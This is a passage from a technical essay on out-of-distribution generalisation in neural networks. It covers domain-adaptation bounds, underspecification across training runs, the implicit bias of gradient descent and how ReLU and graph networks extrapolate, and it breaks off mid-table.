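Engineers often have plenty of inputs from the place where they will use a system, but no correct answers for them. A theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*, describes what those inputs can add. Let f be a classifier from some class of models, with error rate R_P(f) under the training distribution P and R_Q(f) under the new distribution Q. Then

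R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(P, Q) + λ

An ordinary held-out test estimates R_P(f). Δ is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree under P and how often they disagree under Q. It does not depend on the correct labels, so in principle it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both distributions. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any single classifier h in the class achieves, so it is small when one classifier does well under both distributions.

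To prove the bound, let h be that best joint classifier. Under Q, f can be wrong only where h is wrong or where f and h disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most Δ higher under Q than under P. Under P, this probability is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h), because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

Nobody can estimate λ without labels from the new domain. Suppose the new domain has the same inputs as the old one but every label is reversed. Then Δ is zero and R_P(f) may be tiny, but λ is 1, because any classifier that is right under P is wrong under Q. Nobody could detect the reversal from unlabelled inputs. Anyone who uses the bound to predict success is therefore assuming that λ is small.

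Δ is also a problem for large networks, since two of them can agree on all familiar inputs and disagree on all unfamiliar ones. Δ is then at least the share of unfamiliar inputs under Q, and when every input under Q is unfamiliar, the bound allows any error rate. Similar bounds for numerical predictions add a distance between the distributions to the ordinary error. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) object to these bounds in *Into the Danger Zone*. More training data can reduce the ordinary error to zero, but it does not change the distance.

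### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for the problem in working systems. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar held-out error. Those models may behave differently outside the training distribution.

The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people transmit a disease at a rate β per day and stay infectious for D days on average. Early in the outbreak, the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this rate. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less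 than 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

For images, the team trained the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model, pre-trained on about 300 million images, was much more accurate throughout, but its standard deviation also rose, from 0.1 points on ordinary images to 1.9 on images with reduced contrast.

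Language models gave a more extreme result. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports 100 training runs that started from the same copy of BERT, an early pre-trained language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final classifier varied. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples. The models were also tested on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy there ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best run was unreliable, but some runs had learned something about word order that others had not.

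*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the runs that generalised better and the runs that failed lie in separate basins. A basin is a region of low loss, and moving from one to another means passing through weights with a higher loss. More training on the same examples would therefore be unlikely to turn a failing run into a successful one.

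Small differences between runs need more caution, because some runs do better on a finite test set by luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT on another language task. The measured error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test data. A range of 66 points is far too wide to be explained by the luck of a finite test set.

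### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A guarantee for unfamiliar inputs needs an assumption that rules out the wrong continuations. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, note that even a network with two layers has no guarantee outside the support without one. They consider functions that are sums of separate parts,

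f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …

in which each part may be any function of its own input or group of inputs. They prove that such a model extrapolates to new distributions if each input on its own keeps roughly the same distribution and the inputs are not too strongly correlated in training. The combinations of inputs may change much more.

A case with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows why. If f is a sum of two parts, then

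f(1,1) = f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0)

so three of the combinations determine the fourth, which need never appear in training. If the training data contain only (0,0) and (1,1), the two inputs always change together. The data then fix the total effect of changing both but leave open how much of it belongs to each, and f(1,0) could be anything. The condition on correlation excludes this case. The assumption also fails if the inputs interact, as when two drugs are harmless separately and dangerous together. Dong and Ma call their assumptions "stylized", and the theorem does not cover values of a single input that never occurred in training.

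Adcock and colleagues do cover such values for holomorphic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Many solutions of the equations used in physics and engineering are holomorphic. Two holomorphic functions cannot agree exactly on an interval and then differ beyond it, which rules out the sine with an extra piece added after π. However, the sine and its Taylor polynomial are both holomorphic, and they nearly agree on the interval. The theorem therefore also requires the function to be bounded, and smooth enough in each variable for the distance of the extrapolation.

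In the theorem, each input variable lies between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω in the test. A number b_i is small if the function is very smooth in the i-th variable, and s is an overall allowance. When all the variables have the same ω, the main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · Σ b_i < s, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

The number p, between 0 and 1, determines how fast the error falls with more data. Apart from logarithmic factors and noise, the error with m examples shrinks like m^(1 − 1/p), or roughly as 1/m when p = 1/2. With p = 1/2, extending the range by 10% requires Σ b_i to be below about s/2.8, and doubling it requires Σ b_i to be below about s/51. If the condition holds, the bound applies to every test distribution within the larger range, even one entirely outside the training range. More data drive the error towards zero, which bounds with an added distance term cannot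 guarantee.

The guarantee applies to any function that minimises the training loss within a suitably built class of polynomials or networks, so it would not matter which minimiser gradient descent found there. But the networks in the proof are designed to imitate polynomials, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent on an ordinary network reaches a comparable solution. Adcock and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, including one that predicts the weight of an aircraft wing from its design. The error outside the training range fell steadily as they added data, though more slowly than the error inside it.

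### What remains of the case against gradient descent

A person who saw only the 100 noisy measurements would face the same 60% limit as a network. People do better when they know something else, such as that the measurements come from a vibrating string. They bring so much background knowledge to most problems that they may not notice using it. Other kinds of model have the same difficulty as neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different representatives of groups of closely correlated genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their ranking on that data was only weakly correlated with their ranking on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

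The first premise is therefore true but gives no reason to single out gradient descent. It also leaves open whether training favours functions that are correct outside the training distribution. Sutton denies that gradient descent favours such functions. The repeated runs give him some support, because the random seed determined whether a copy of BERT used word order at all.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested their 50 ImageNet classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. On average, a classifier was right on 25.9% of the images, while two classifiers gave the same answer on 49.1%. A typical pair therefore gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the images. This suggests that the runs shared preferences that the correct labels did not dictate, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of gradient descent from the effects of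 the architecture and the training images.

One experiment in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* comes closer to showing a fault in gradient descent itself. Networks had to predict labels that repeated with a fixed period along a sequence, and they were tested on positions later than any in training. When the features had the exact period built in, the average error was at most about 0.2%. Other versions had to learn the frequencies of their features during training. They could represent the right period, and the training positions covered four full repetitions, but gradient descent did not reliably find that period from a random start.

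## Which solution gradient descent picks among those that fit

Linear regression is the easiest place to check Sutton's claim that nothing in the algorithm favours a good solution, because a short calculation shows which solution gradient descent reaches.

### The smallest weights that fit

A linear model has no hidden layers. It returns f_w(x) = w · x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. With the squared error, a step on example i changes the weights by

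−2η (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

Everything in front of x_i is a single number, so each step adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs, whatever the batch size or the order of the examples.

Let w be the exact fit that training reaches, and let w + v be any other exact fit. Both give the same outputs on the training inputs, so v · x_i = 0 for every i. Hence v is at right angles to every training input, and also to w, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras,

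|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|²

so every other exact fit has larger weights. Gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector), although the loss contains no term for the norm.

Suppose the true rule is y = x1 + x2 and the training inputs are (1,0) and (2,0), with answers 1 and 2. All weights of the form (1, a) fit exactly. Each step adds a multiple of (1,0) to the weights, so if the second weight starts at zero, it stays there and training ends at (1,0). For the input (1,3), the model then returns 1, but the right answer is 4. If the second weight had started at 5, it would have stayed at 5 and the model would return 16. A starting value of 1 would give the right answer by luck.

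When gradient descent starts from zero, it gives no weight to a direction absent from the training inputs. Giving x2 no weight would be correct if x2 were irrelevant. The outcome also depends on the feature map. If the model receives x1 + x2 and x2 as its two inputs, the training inputs are still (1,0) and (2,0), and the learned weights are still (1,0), but the model now computes x1 + x2 and returns 4 at the same test point.

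### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually have a loss that never reaches zero. With labels of +1 and −1, the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's output multiplied by the label. Once a linear classifier has separated the two classes, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit, although the classifier's decisions depend only on their direction.

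Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. When the weights are large, an example contributes about e^(−u) to the gradient. An example with u = 10 then contributes about 150 times as much as one with u = 15, so the examples nearest the boundary determine where it lies. The result holds for any linearly separable data and any starting weights, provided the learning rate is small enough.

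With a positive example at (1,0) and a negative one at (−1,0), the maximum-margin classifier ignores x2. A starting weight of 5 on x2 still never changes, but the weight on x1 keeps growing, so x2 stops mattering in the limit. However, the weight on x1 grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps, and at a learning rate near 1 it would take on the order of 10^21 steps to reach 50. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss after t steps falls like 1/t, while the gap to the largest possible margin shrinks only like 1/ln t. They suggest that this slow convergence is why it can help to continue training after the training error has reached zero. Slow convergence also means that a real classifier's response to unfamiliar inputs may still depend on its random starting weights.

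This preference is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam changes it, and that a method that adjusts one weight at a time maximises a margin measured differently. Theorems of this kind are hard to extend to other networks. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) criticises existing results because researchers mostly prove them case by case and many of the proofs assume that training converges.

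### Low frequencies and low degrees

For nonlinear networks, researchers usually describe the preference as one for simple functions. One version is called spectral bias. Any reasonable curve is a sum of slow and fast waves, and networks tend to learn the slow ones first. Suppose all the training inputs are whole numbers and every answer is 1. The constant 1 fits, and so does cos(2πx), which completes one full wave between each pair of neighbouring inputs. Halfway between those inputs, the constant is still 1 but the cosine is −1. A learner biased towards low frequencies returns the constant.

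In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied functions of yes-or-no inputs, each written as +1 or −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Degree is the counterpart of frequency here. A majority vote among three people, for example, is (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2, which has degree 3. In the test they call "generalization on the unseen", the network trains on every input in one part of the space and is tested on the other part. This is a pure support shift, since the training data have no gaps inside the familiar part.

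Suppose x2 = 1 throughout training and the target is x1·x2. This product equals x1 on the training inputs, so both functions fit, as does any mixture (1 − a)·x1 + a·x1·x2. A network that learns x1, the lowest-degree fit, gives the opposite of the right answer whenever x2 = −1. If the target had been x1, the training data would have been identical, and the same network would have been right on every input.

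In general, the lowest-degree fit is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients at the highest degree, then at the next degree down, and so on. This fit is unique. If voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, the lowest-degree fit to the majority vote is (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2. It agrees with the majority on all six combinations in the training data. When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, it returns +1, although the majority is −1.

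Abbe and colleagues prove that some models learn the lowest-degree fit. Their most general theorem covers random-features models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and gradient descent changes only the output weights. Training is then linear regression on the hidden units, so it finds the smallest output weights that fit the training data. In a typical hidden unit, a product of k of the d inputs has a squared coefficient of about 1/d^k, so expressing that product requires output weights with a squared norm of order d^k. With 100 inputs, a product of two therefore requires a squared norm roughly 100 times as large as a single input does. If the target depends on only a fixed number of the inputs, the learned function approaches the lowest-degree fit as the number of hidden units and then d grow. The theorem also requires the nonlinear function in the hidden units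 to meet a condition, which the ReLU meets only in a weaker form. The square function does not meet it, because it allows products of two inputs to be expressed with output weights as small as those for single inputs.

Abbe and colleagues' other two theorems cover networks without nonlinear functions, when the target is linear and one input is always 1 in training, which makes it indistinguishable from a constant term. In ordinary linear regression starting from zero, the input's weight and the constant term receive the same updates, so each ends up with half of the total. Deeper networks with small starting weights learn the constant term in the last layer first, because the updates to all other weights are small at the start. The input's share of the total then tends to zero as the starting weights shrink. Abbe and colleagues prove this for networks in which each input has its own chain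 of weights, and for fully connected networks with two layers under a condition on the starting weights. For deeper fully connected networks, it is a conjecture.

The experiments used every permitted combination of 15 inputs, with ten repeats of each run. One target was the product of two inputs, with the case in which both are −1 held out. A transformer in which every position could attend to every other learned something very close to the sum of the two inputs minus 1. That function returns −3 in the held-out case, where the right answer is 1. Another target stayed the same when all the inputs moved round by one place. The transformer again learned a lower-degree function, which lacked this symmetry.

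The preference was weaker in other networks. Plain networks with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree product, and large learning rates could increase that part. Abbe and colleagues also tested transformers in which each position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most LLMs, without separate position information. When the target was the product of the first two inputs and the first was frozen, the learned function had a coefficient of 0.55 on that product. When the second was frozen instead, the coefficient was −0.02. Adding position information reduced the first coefficient from 0.55 to 0.17. When the target was a product of four inputs and there were no others, the transformer with full attention almost recovered the true function despite a frozen input. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it learned the lowest-degree fit instead.

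### Are trained networks kernel machines?

A more general argument claims that gradient descent makes every network an interpolator. A single training step on example i shifts the output at x in proportion to K(x, x_i), the overlap between the gradients at the two inputs. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these shifts over the whole of training. For a loss summed over the examples, and in the limit of very small steps, the final output is

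f(x) = f_0(x) − Σ ∫ ℓ′_i(t) K_t(x, x_i) dt

Here f_0 is the untrained network, ℓ′_i(t) is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on example i at time t, and K_t is K computed with the weights at time t. Domingos calls the integral of K_t the path kernel. A kernel machine is an older kind of model that stores training examples and computes its output for a new input as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to them. Domingos concludes that deep networks also memorise their training data and compare new inputs with it. He thinks this helps explain why performance can drop quickly as an input moves away from the nearest training example.

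The formula is correct, but it does not imply that a model will fail far from its training data. It follows from the chain rule and applies to any differentiable model trained by gradient descent in very small steps, including models that extrapolate perfectly. The one-weight network that learned w = 3 from the single example x = 2 extrapolates perfectly if the true rule is y = 3x. At x = 10, the starting weight of 1 contributes 10 and the training example contributes 20, which gives the right answer of 30.

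Domingos notes that similarity here means similar gradients, so inputs that are far apart, such as the peaks of a sine wave, can still count as close. He also acknowledges that the coefficients in his formula change with the input x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has one fixed coefficient for each training example. The path kernel depends on the route that the weights took, so one can compute it only after training the network. The formula therefore describes what a network has learned but doesn't predict how the network will extrapolate beyond the data.

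Domingos's proof assumes tiny steps. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends it to SGD and Adam with ordinary learning rates, for the average output over random batches and up to an error proportional to the learning rate. The extension assumes a smoothness that ReLU networks lack. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2023) tested Domingos's claim on examples. When networks had to recover a shape from its boundary, the paper found no extrapolation beyond the region they had learned, even where their structure would have allowed it. This experiment supports the sceptics, but the formula itself does not, because it would also hold for a network that had succeeded.

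### The algorithm or the architecture

Sutton's complaint is about gradient descent, so it matters whether these preferences come from the algorithm or from the network's design.

Many theorists have attributed SGD's good generalisation to the noise from small batches. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) removed this noise by computing every gradient on the full training set. On CIFAR-10, without random changes to the images, SGD reached 84.3% accuracy with standard settings and 90.1% with careful tuning, while training without any randomness reached 89.2%. On a fixed data set ten times as large, SGD reached 95.2% and full-batch training 95.1%. To reach these figures, full-batch training needed a limit on the size of gradients and an added regularisation term. Longer training alone gave only 88.4% on the larger data set. The noise is therefore unnecessary for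 good generalisation, provided that explicit measures like these replace it. The experiment still used gradient descent, so it does not rule out that gradient descent itself favours solutions that generalise.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with methods that use no gradients. The simplest of these, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a set fits the training data. They found that these methods matched SGD's test accuracy when there were few training examples, the only setting in which the methods are practical.

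Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, used SGD to train between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, each to zero training error on a two-class task, and recorded the labels that each network gave to a fixed test set. With 100 test images there are about 10^30 possible lists of labels. They then estimated how likely each list would be if one drew the weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. Drawing these networks directly would have taken far too long, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, data sets and variants of SGD. Random weights that fit the data were much more likely to produce simple functions with few test errors, and the choice of optimiser or batch size made only small differences. The researchers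 conclude that SGD is not the main source of the preference for such functions.

A theorem in *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) may explain why random weights do so well. Suppose a small ReLU network with d layers of w units explains the data, and someone draws random weights for a larger network with D layers of W units, keeping only those that fit the training data exactly. The large network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, so good solutions occupy far more of the space of weights than bad ones. With n training examples, the probability of an error on a new example is then at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a small network with 3 layers of 10 units and a large one with 10 layers of 1,000, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about ten million weights. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound that holds even when some training labels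 are wrong.

These results explain success on new examples from the training distribution. Madhow and Wang's bound covers only that case, and Mingard and colleagues distinguished networks by their answers on test sets from the same benchmarks. On unfamiliar inputs, gradient descent can match random sampling exactly and still predict badly. In the regression with training inputs (1,0) and (2,0), suppose gradient descent draws its starting weights, and random sampling its guesses, from the same normal distribution. Both then end with a first weight of 1 and a random second weight, so their predictions at (1,3) are random, with the same distribution.

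*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* tests the two methods on directions the training inputs do not cover. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The true table has low rank, meaning a few rows determine all the others. If the first row of a rank-one table is 4, 2 and the second row starts with 2, the missing number must be 1. A linear regression with a separate weight for every entry would leave it at zero. The paper instead writes the table as a product of several matrices, which amounts to a network with several layers. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent from small starting weights often recovers the true table in such models.

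Guess-and-check gets worse on this task as the layers get wider, until it does no better than choosing weights at random without using the training data. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the table are almost independent, so the known entries provide little information about the missing ones. The proof covers linear layers and some nonlinear functions such as tanh, but not the ReLU. Adding layers instead of widening them improves guess-and-check until it is perfect, though the paper proves this only for linear layers and one way of drawing the weights. To the authors' knowledge, the width result was the first proof that networks sometimes need gradient descent to generalise. The paper also describes a dispute about ordinary networks. Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues, and in their own tests guess-and-check did worse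 than gradient descent, most clearly in wide networks.

The network's components have a large effect of their own. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, computed their outputs on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by its share of high frequencies, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. Virtually all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, biased every type of network towards simpler functions, while multiplying internal signals together biased them towards more complex ones. Width made no difference. They also built a network with no bias towards any frequency.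 Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless.

Only particular network designs, then, favour simple functions. Teney and colleagues found that the complexity of the function a trained network learns correlates strongly with the complexity of the function the same architecture computes with random weights. They warn against assuming that networks naturally generalise well, because researchers have spent years converging on the components that work. This is close to Sutton's own explanation. However, gradient descent can still reach complex functions that random sampling would almost never find in a ReLU network, so it does more than sample the functions that the architecture makes common.

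### When the preference extends beyond the data

*On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) gives a case in which gradient descent provably picks the right continuation although the same architecture contains wrong ones. It concerns linear recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and keep a hidden state h:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t, output = C h_t

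Expanding the state shows that an input from j steps ago contributes C A^j B times its value to the output. The target in the theorem has no memory, so its output depends only on the current input. To match it, the network needs C A^j B to be zero for every j ≥ 1. Training sequences of length k constrain these numbers only up to j = k − 1.

A network with four hidden units can fit short sequences and still fail on longer ones. Suppose it passes each input round a ring of four units and reads its output from the unit where inputs enter. Each input then appears in the output immediately and again four steps later. The network makes no errors on sequences of length 3, but from the fifth step onwards its output wrongly includes old inputs. The paper proves that solutions which fit the training sequences but fail on longer ones exist whenever the network has more units than the training sequences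 have steps, and that gradient descent nevertheless converges to solutions that are correct at every length. Roughly speaking, if part of the trained network's state could carry a signal forward in time, the weights into or out of that part vanish.

The theorem assumes unlimited training data and particular starting weights. In the paper's experiments, the same tendency appeared with standard starting weights and with targets that have memory. This is the clearest counterexample to the claim that nothing in gradient descent favours the right solution, because the data and the architecture allow both right and wrong solutions. But the task is very simple, and a preference for ignoring old inputs is exactly right for the memoryless target.

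In control problems, the system itself can supply the missing directions. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) studies a controller that steers a linear system, and shows that whether it works from starting states absent from training depends on how far the system explores from the training states. The reason is the same as in linear regression. Each update to a linear controller is a sum over the states that the system passed through, so the weights don't change in directions that the system never visits. Suppose that training always starts from the state (1,0). If the system tends to turn this state towards (0,1), the controller is trained in both directions, but if the second coordinate always stays at zero, the weights for that coordinate never change. The paper's experiments showed a similar dependence in nonlinear systems with neural networks as controllers,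 and it suggests choosing the starting states for training accordingly.

### A preference, right for some tasks

The second premise is false as a statement about the algorithm. Gradient descent on a linear model has a definite bias towards certain exact fits, and on the recurrent networks this bias leads to fits that extrapolate. But no bias can be right for every task. For example, if x2 is always 1 in training, the targets x1 and x1·x2 produce the same training data but differ when x2 takes other values. Sutton is therefore right that gradient descent has no general tendency towards correct continuations, though the same is true of every algorithm that learns from data alone.

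How often the preference suits real tasks is an empirical question, but knowing the preference at least makes some failures predictable. Abbe and colleagues could write down in advance the wrong function their transformer would learn, including the −3 it would return instead of 1.

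## How trained networks continue outside the range of their data

The third premise of the sceptical argument is that a network's default behaviour outside the range of its data is wrong for most tasks. When inputs and answers are numerical, theorems and measurements describe this default closely enough to show which tasks it suits.

### Straight lines away from the origin

A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied how soon this function settles into a straight line outside the training data. Its theorems apply to an idealised network that is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns in infinitely small steps. In this limit, the neural tangent kernel K(x, x_i), which determines how much a training step on example x_i changes the output at x, stays the same throughout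 training. The trained network then makes the same predictions as a kernel machine that uses K to measure similarity.

The theorem on linear continuation covers networks with one hidden layer, trained with the squared error. Along the ray of points tv from the origin in any direction v, the slope of the network's output approaches a constant β_v as t grows, with an error of at most order 1/t. The constant depends on the training data and can differ between directions.

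Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray, because it has finitely many linear pieces. But the last change in slope could be a million times further out than the data, and the network might follow any curve until then. The theorem is stronger because it limits how much the slope can still change at a given distance.

A rough calculation explains the rate. Along the ray, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(w · x + b) switches on or off at t = −b/(w · v). If b and w · v are independent standard normal variables, about 3% of the units switch beyond t = 10 and 0.3% beyond t = 100. Training barely changes the individual weights of a very wide network, so few units switch far along the ray even after training.

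Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. From the edge of the training region, they followed each network's output in 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each. In more than 96% of cases, the line accounted for over 99% of the variation. A bend close to the edge has little effect on this measure, because most of the 100 points lie well beyond it.

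For the network that fits x² up to 3 and continues with slope 6, the output beyond 3 is 6x − 9, so the error is

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

The error is 4 at x = 5, 49 at x = 10 and 9,409 at x = 100. A different final slope would change these numbers, but no straight line stays close to a parabola. Xu and colleagues trained networks on squares, cosines and square roots, and all of them extrapolated badly.

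Networks with other activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions inside the units) continue differently outside the range of their data. *Exactness at Inference* reports a network of 64 GELU units trained on x² between −3 and 3. The GELU is a smooth relative of the ReLU and is common in transformers. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but fitting a parabola normally takes units facing both ways, so the network's output grew in both directions. A network of sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

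### When a straight line is the right continuation

A network that continues in a straight line can match a linear function at any distance if it has learned the correct slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised setting, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows. This requires the training distribution's support to contain a connected region that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if the inputs are d vectors at right angles to each other and their opposites, whereas ordinary linear regression needs only d examples.

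A network with one input and hidden units of the form ReLU(wx) shows why it matters that the training data include both positive and negative inputs. Units with a positive w are active only for positive inputs, and units with a negative w only for negative inputs. Suppose the target is y = 2x and all training inputs are positive. The units with a negative w then output zero on every example, so their gradient is zero and they never change. If the network is very wide, it can be right for every positive x, however large, while its output at x = −5 remains at its random starting value instead of −10. Adding a training example at x = −1 would correct this.

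The experimental results matched the theorem. When the target was a linear function of up to 32 inputs, networks trained on values up to 5 or 10 in size extrapolated well to values up to 50 if the training data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 in training, or when some inputs were always positive.

The sum of the absolute values of the inputs is linear along each ray from the origin, although it is not a linear function overall. A ReLU network could therefore continue it correctly outside the training range without contradicting the first theorem. Xu and colleagues found that networks did so with some training settings but not with others.

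### Activation functions matched to the target

A designer who knows the shape of the target can choose a matching activation function. Xu and colleagues tried this with tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), the cosine and the square. Networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target, but for a tanh target the training range also had to be wide enough. For a quadratic target, a network with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated well, but one with three did not. Squaring three times gives polynomials of degree eight, which have many more ways to continue incorrectly outside the training range. Cosine units were hard to train, so the researchers tested them only on targets with one or two inputs.

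A network whose units superficially match the target function can still fail completely outside its training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, networks learned sin(x² + y²) from points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the centre and were tested at distances of 2.2 to 4. Sine units gave a training loss ten to a hundred times lower than ReLU units, but their test error was still between 1.10 and 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the ReLU network. Always answering zero would have done better, because the target stays between −1 and 1. Each first-layer unit computes the sine of a weighted sum of x and y, but the target is the sine of x² + y², so the network still had to learn the x² + y² part itself.

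### A minimum built into the network

Some networks have extrapolated well even on tasks that are far from linear, such as finding shortest paths. Xu and colleagues explain this by separating the nonlinear steps of a task, which a designer can build in, from the linear steps, which the network can learn.

In the shortest-path task, the input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge has a length. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every node in rounds. It begins with distance 0 for the source and a very large number for all other nodes. In round k, each node u looks at its neighbours v and updates its distance:

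d_k(u) = min over v of [ d_(k−1)(v) + length(v, u) ]

Each node also counts as its own neighbour at length 0, so it keeps its old distance when no route through another neighbour is shorter. Suppose an edge of length 2 joins S and A, one of length 3 joins A and B, and one of length 6 joins S and B. After one round from the source S, A has distance 2 and B has distance 6. In the next round, B's distance becomes the smaller of 0 + 6 and 2 + 3, which is 5.

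A graph neural network also works in rounds. Each node stores some numbers, written h(u). In each round, a small ReLU network g processes the numbers of the node and a neighbour together with the length of the edge between them, and the node combines the results from all its neighbours. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the update is

h_k(u) = min over v of g( h_(k−1)(u), h_(k−1)(v), length(v, u) )

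The two updates are identical if g adds its second and third inputs. Addition is linear, so g can remain correct for edges longer than any in training. Most graph networks instead sum the results from the neighbours. For these networks to match Bellman-Ford, g would have to learn a nonlinear function, which a ReLU network will usually continue wrongly outside the training range.

Xu and colleagues trained networks with a built-in minimum and networks with a sum on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and, in one variant, edge lengths up to 10. Only the networks with a minimum extrapolated well, although the choice made much less difference within the training range. No shortest path needed more than the networks' three rounds, so the experiment did not test paths with more steps.

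The results also depended on the training graphs. For the simpler task of finding the largest number of neighbours that any node has, Xu and colleagues prove that a network with a built-in maximum can learn the right function from sufficiently varied graphs. If every training graph is a single ring, each node has two neighbours and the answer is always 2, so the data contain no information about maxima. Networks trained on rings made larger errors on other graphs than networks trained on trees. On shortest paths, training only on very sparse or very dense graphs increased the error.

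A feature map can supply the nonlinear step instead. In another experiment, graph networks predicted the next velocities of three stars that attract each other by gravity. The stars were always at least 30 metres apart in training, but between 1 and 20 metres apart in one test. Networks given only masses, positions and velocities extrapolated badly. They did better when each edge also carried the other star's mass multiplied by the difference in position and divided by the cube of the distance. This quantity is proportional to the acceleration caused by the other star, so the network only had to add up the accelerations, scale them and add the old velocity. The acceleration at 5 metres is 36 times that at 30 metres, so the network still had to continue a linear function well outside its training range.

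### Drift towards a constant answer

For images and text, by contrast, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often move towards the best constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. This is the answer that gives the lowest average training loss if the model ignores the input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data. For squared error, it is the average of the training answers.

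They tested this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for the images and a transformer for the text:

| Dataset | How the test inputs differed from the training inputs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial damage such as noise |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome | Ordinary photographs, art and clip art, after training on product images |
| BREEDS living-17 | New subclasses of the same classes of living things |
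| BREEDS non-living-26 | New subclasses of the same classes of objects |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace | Blurred faces |
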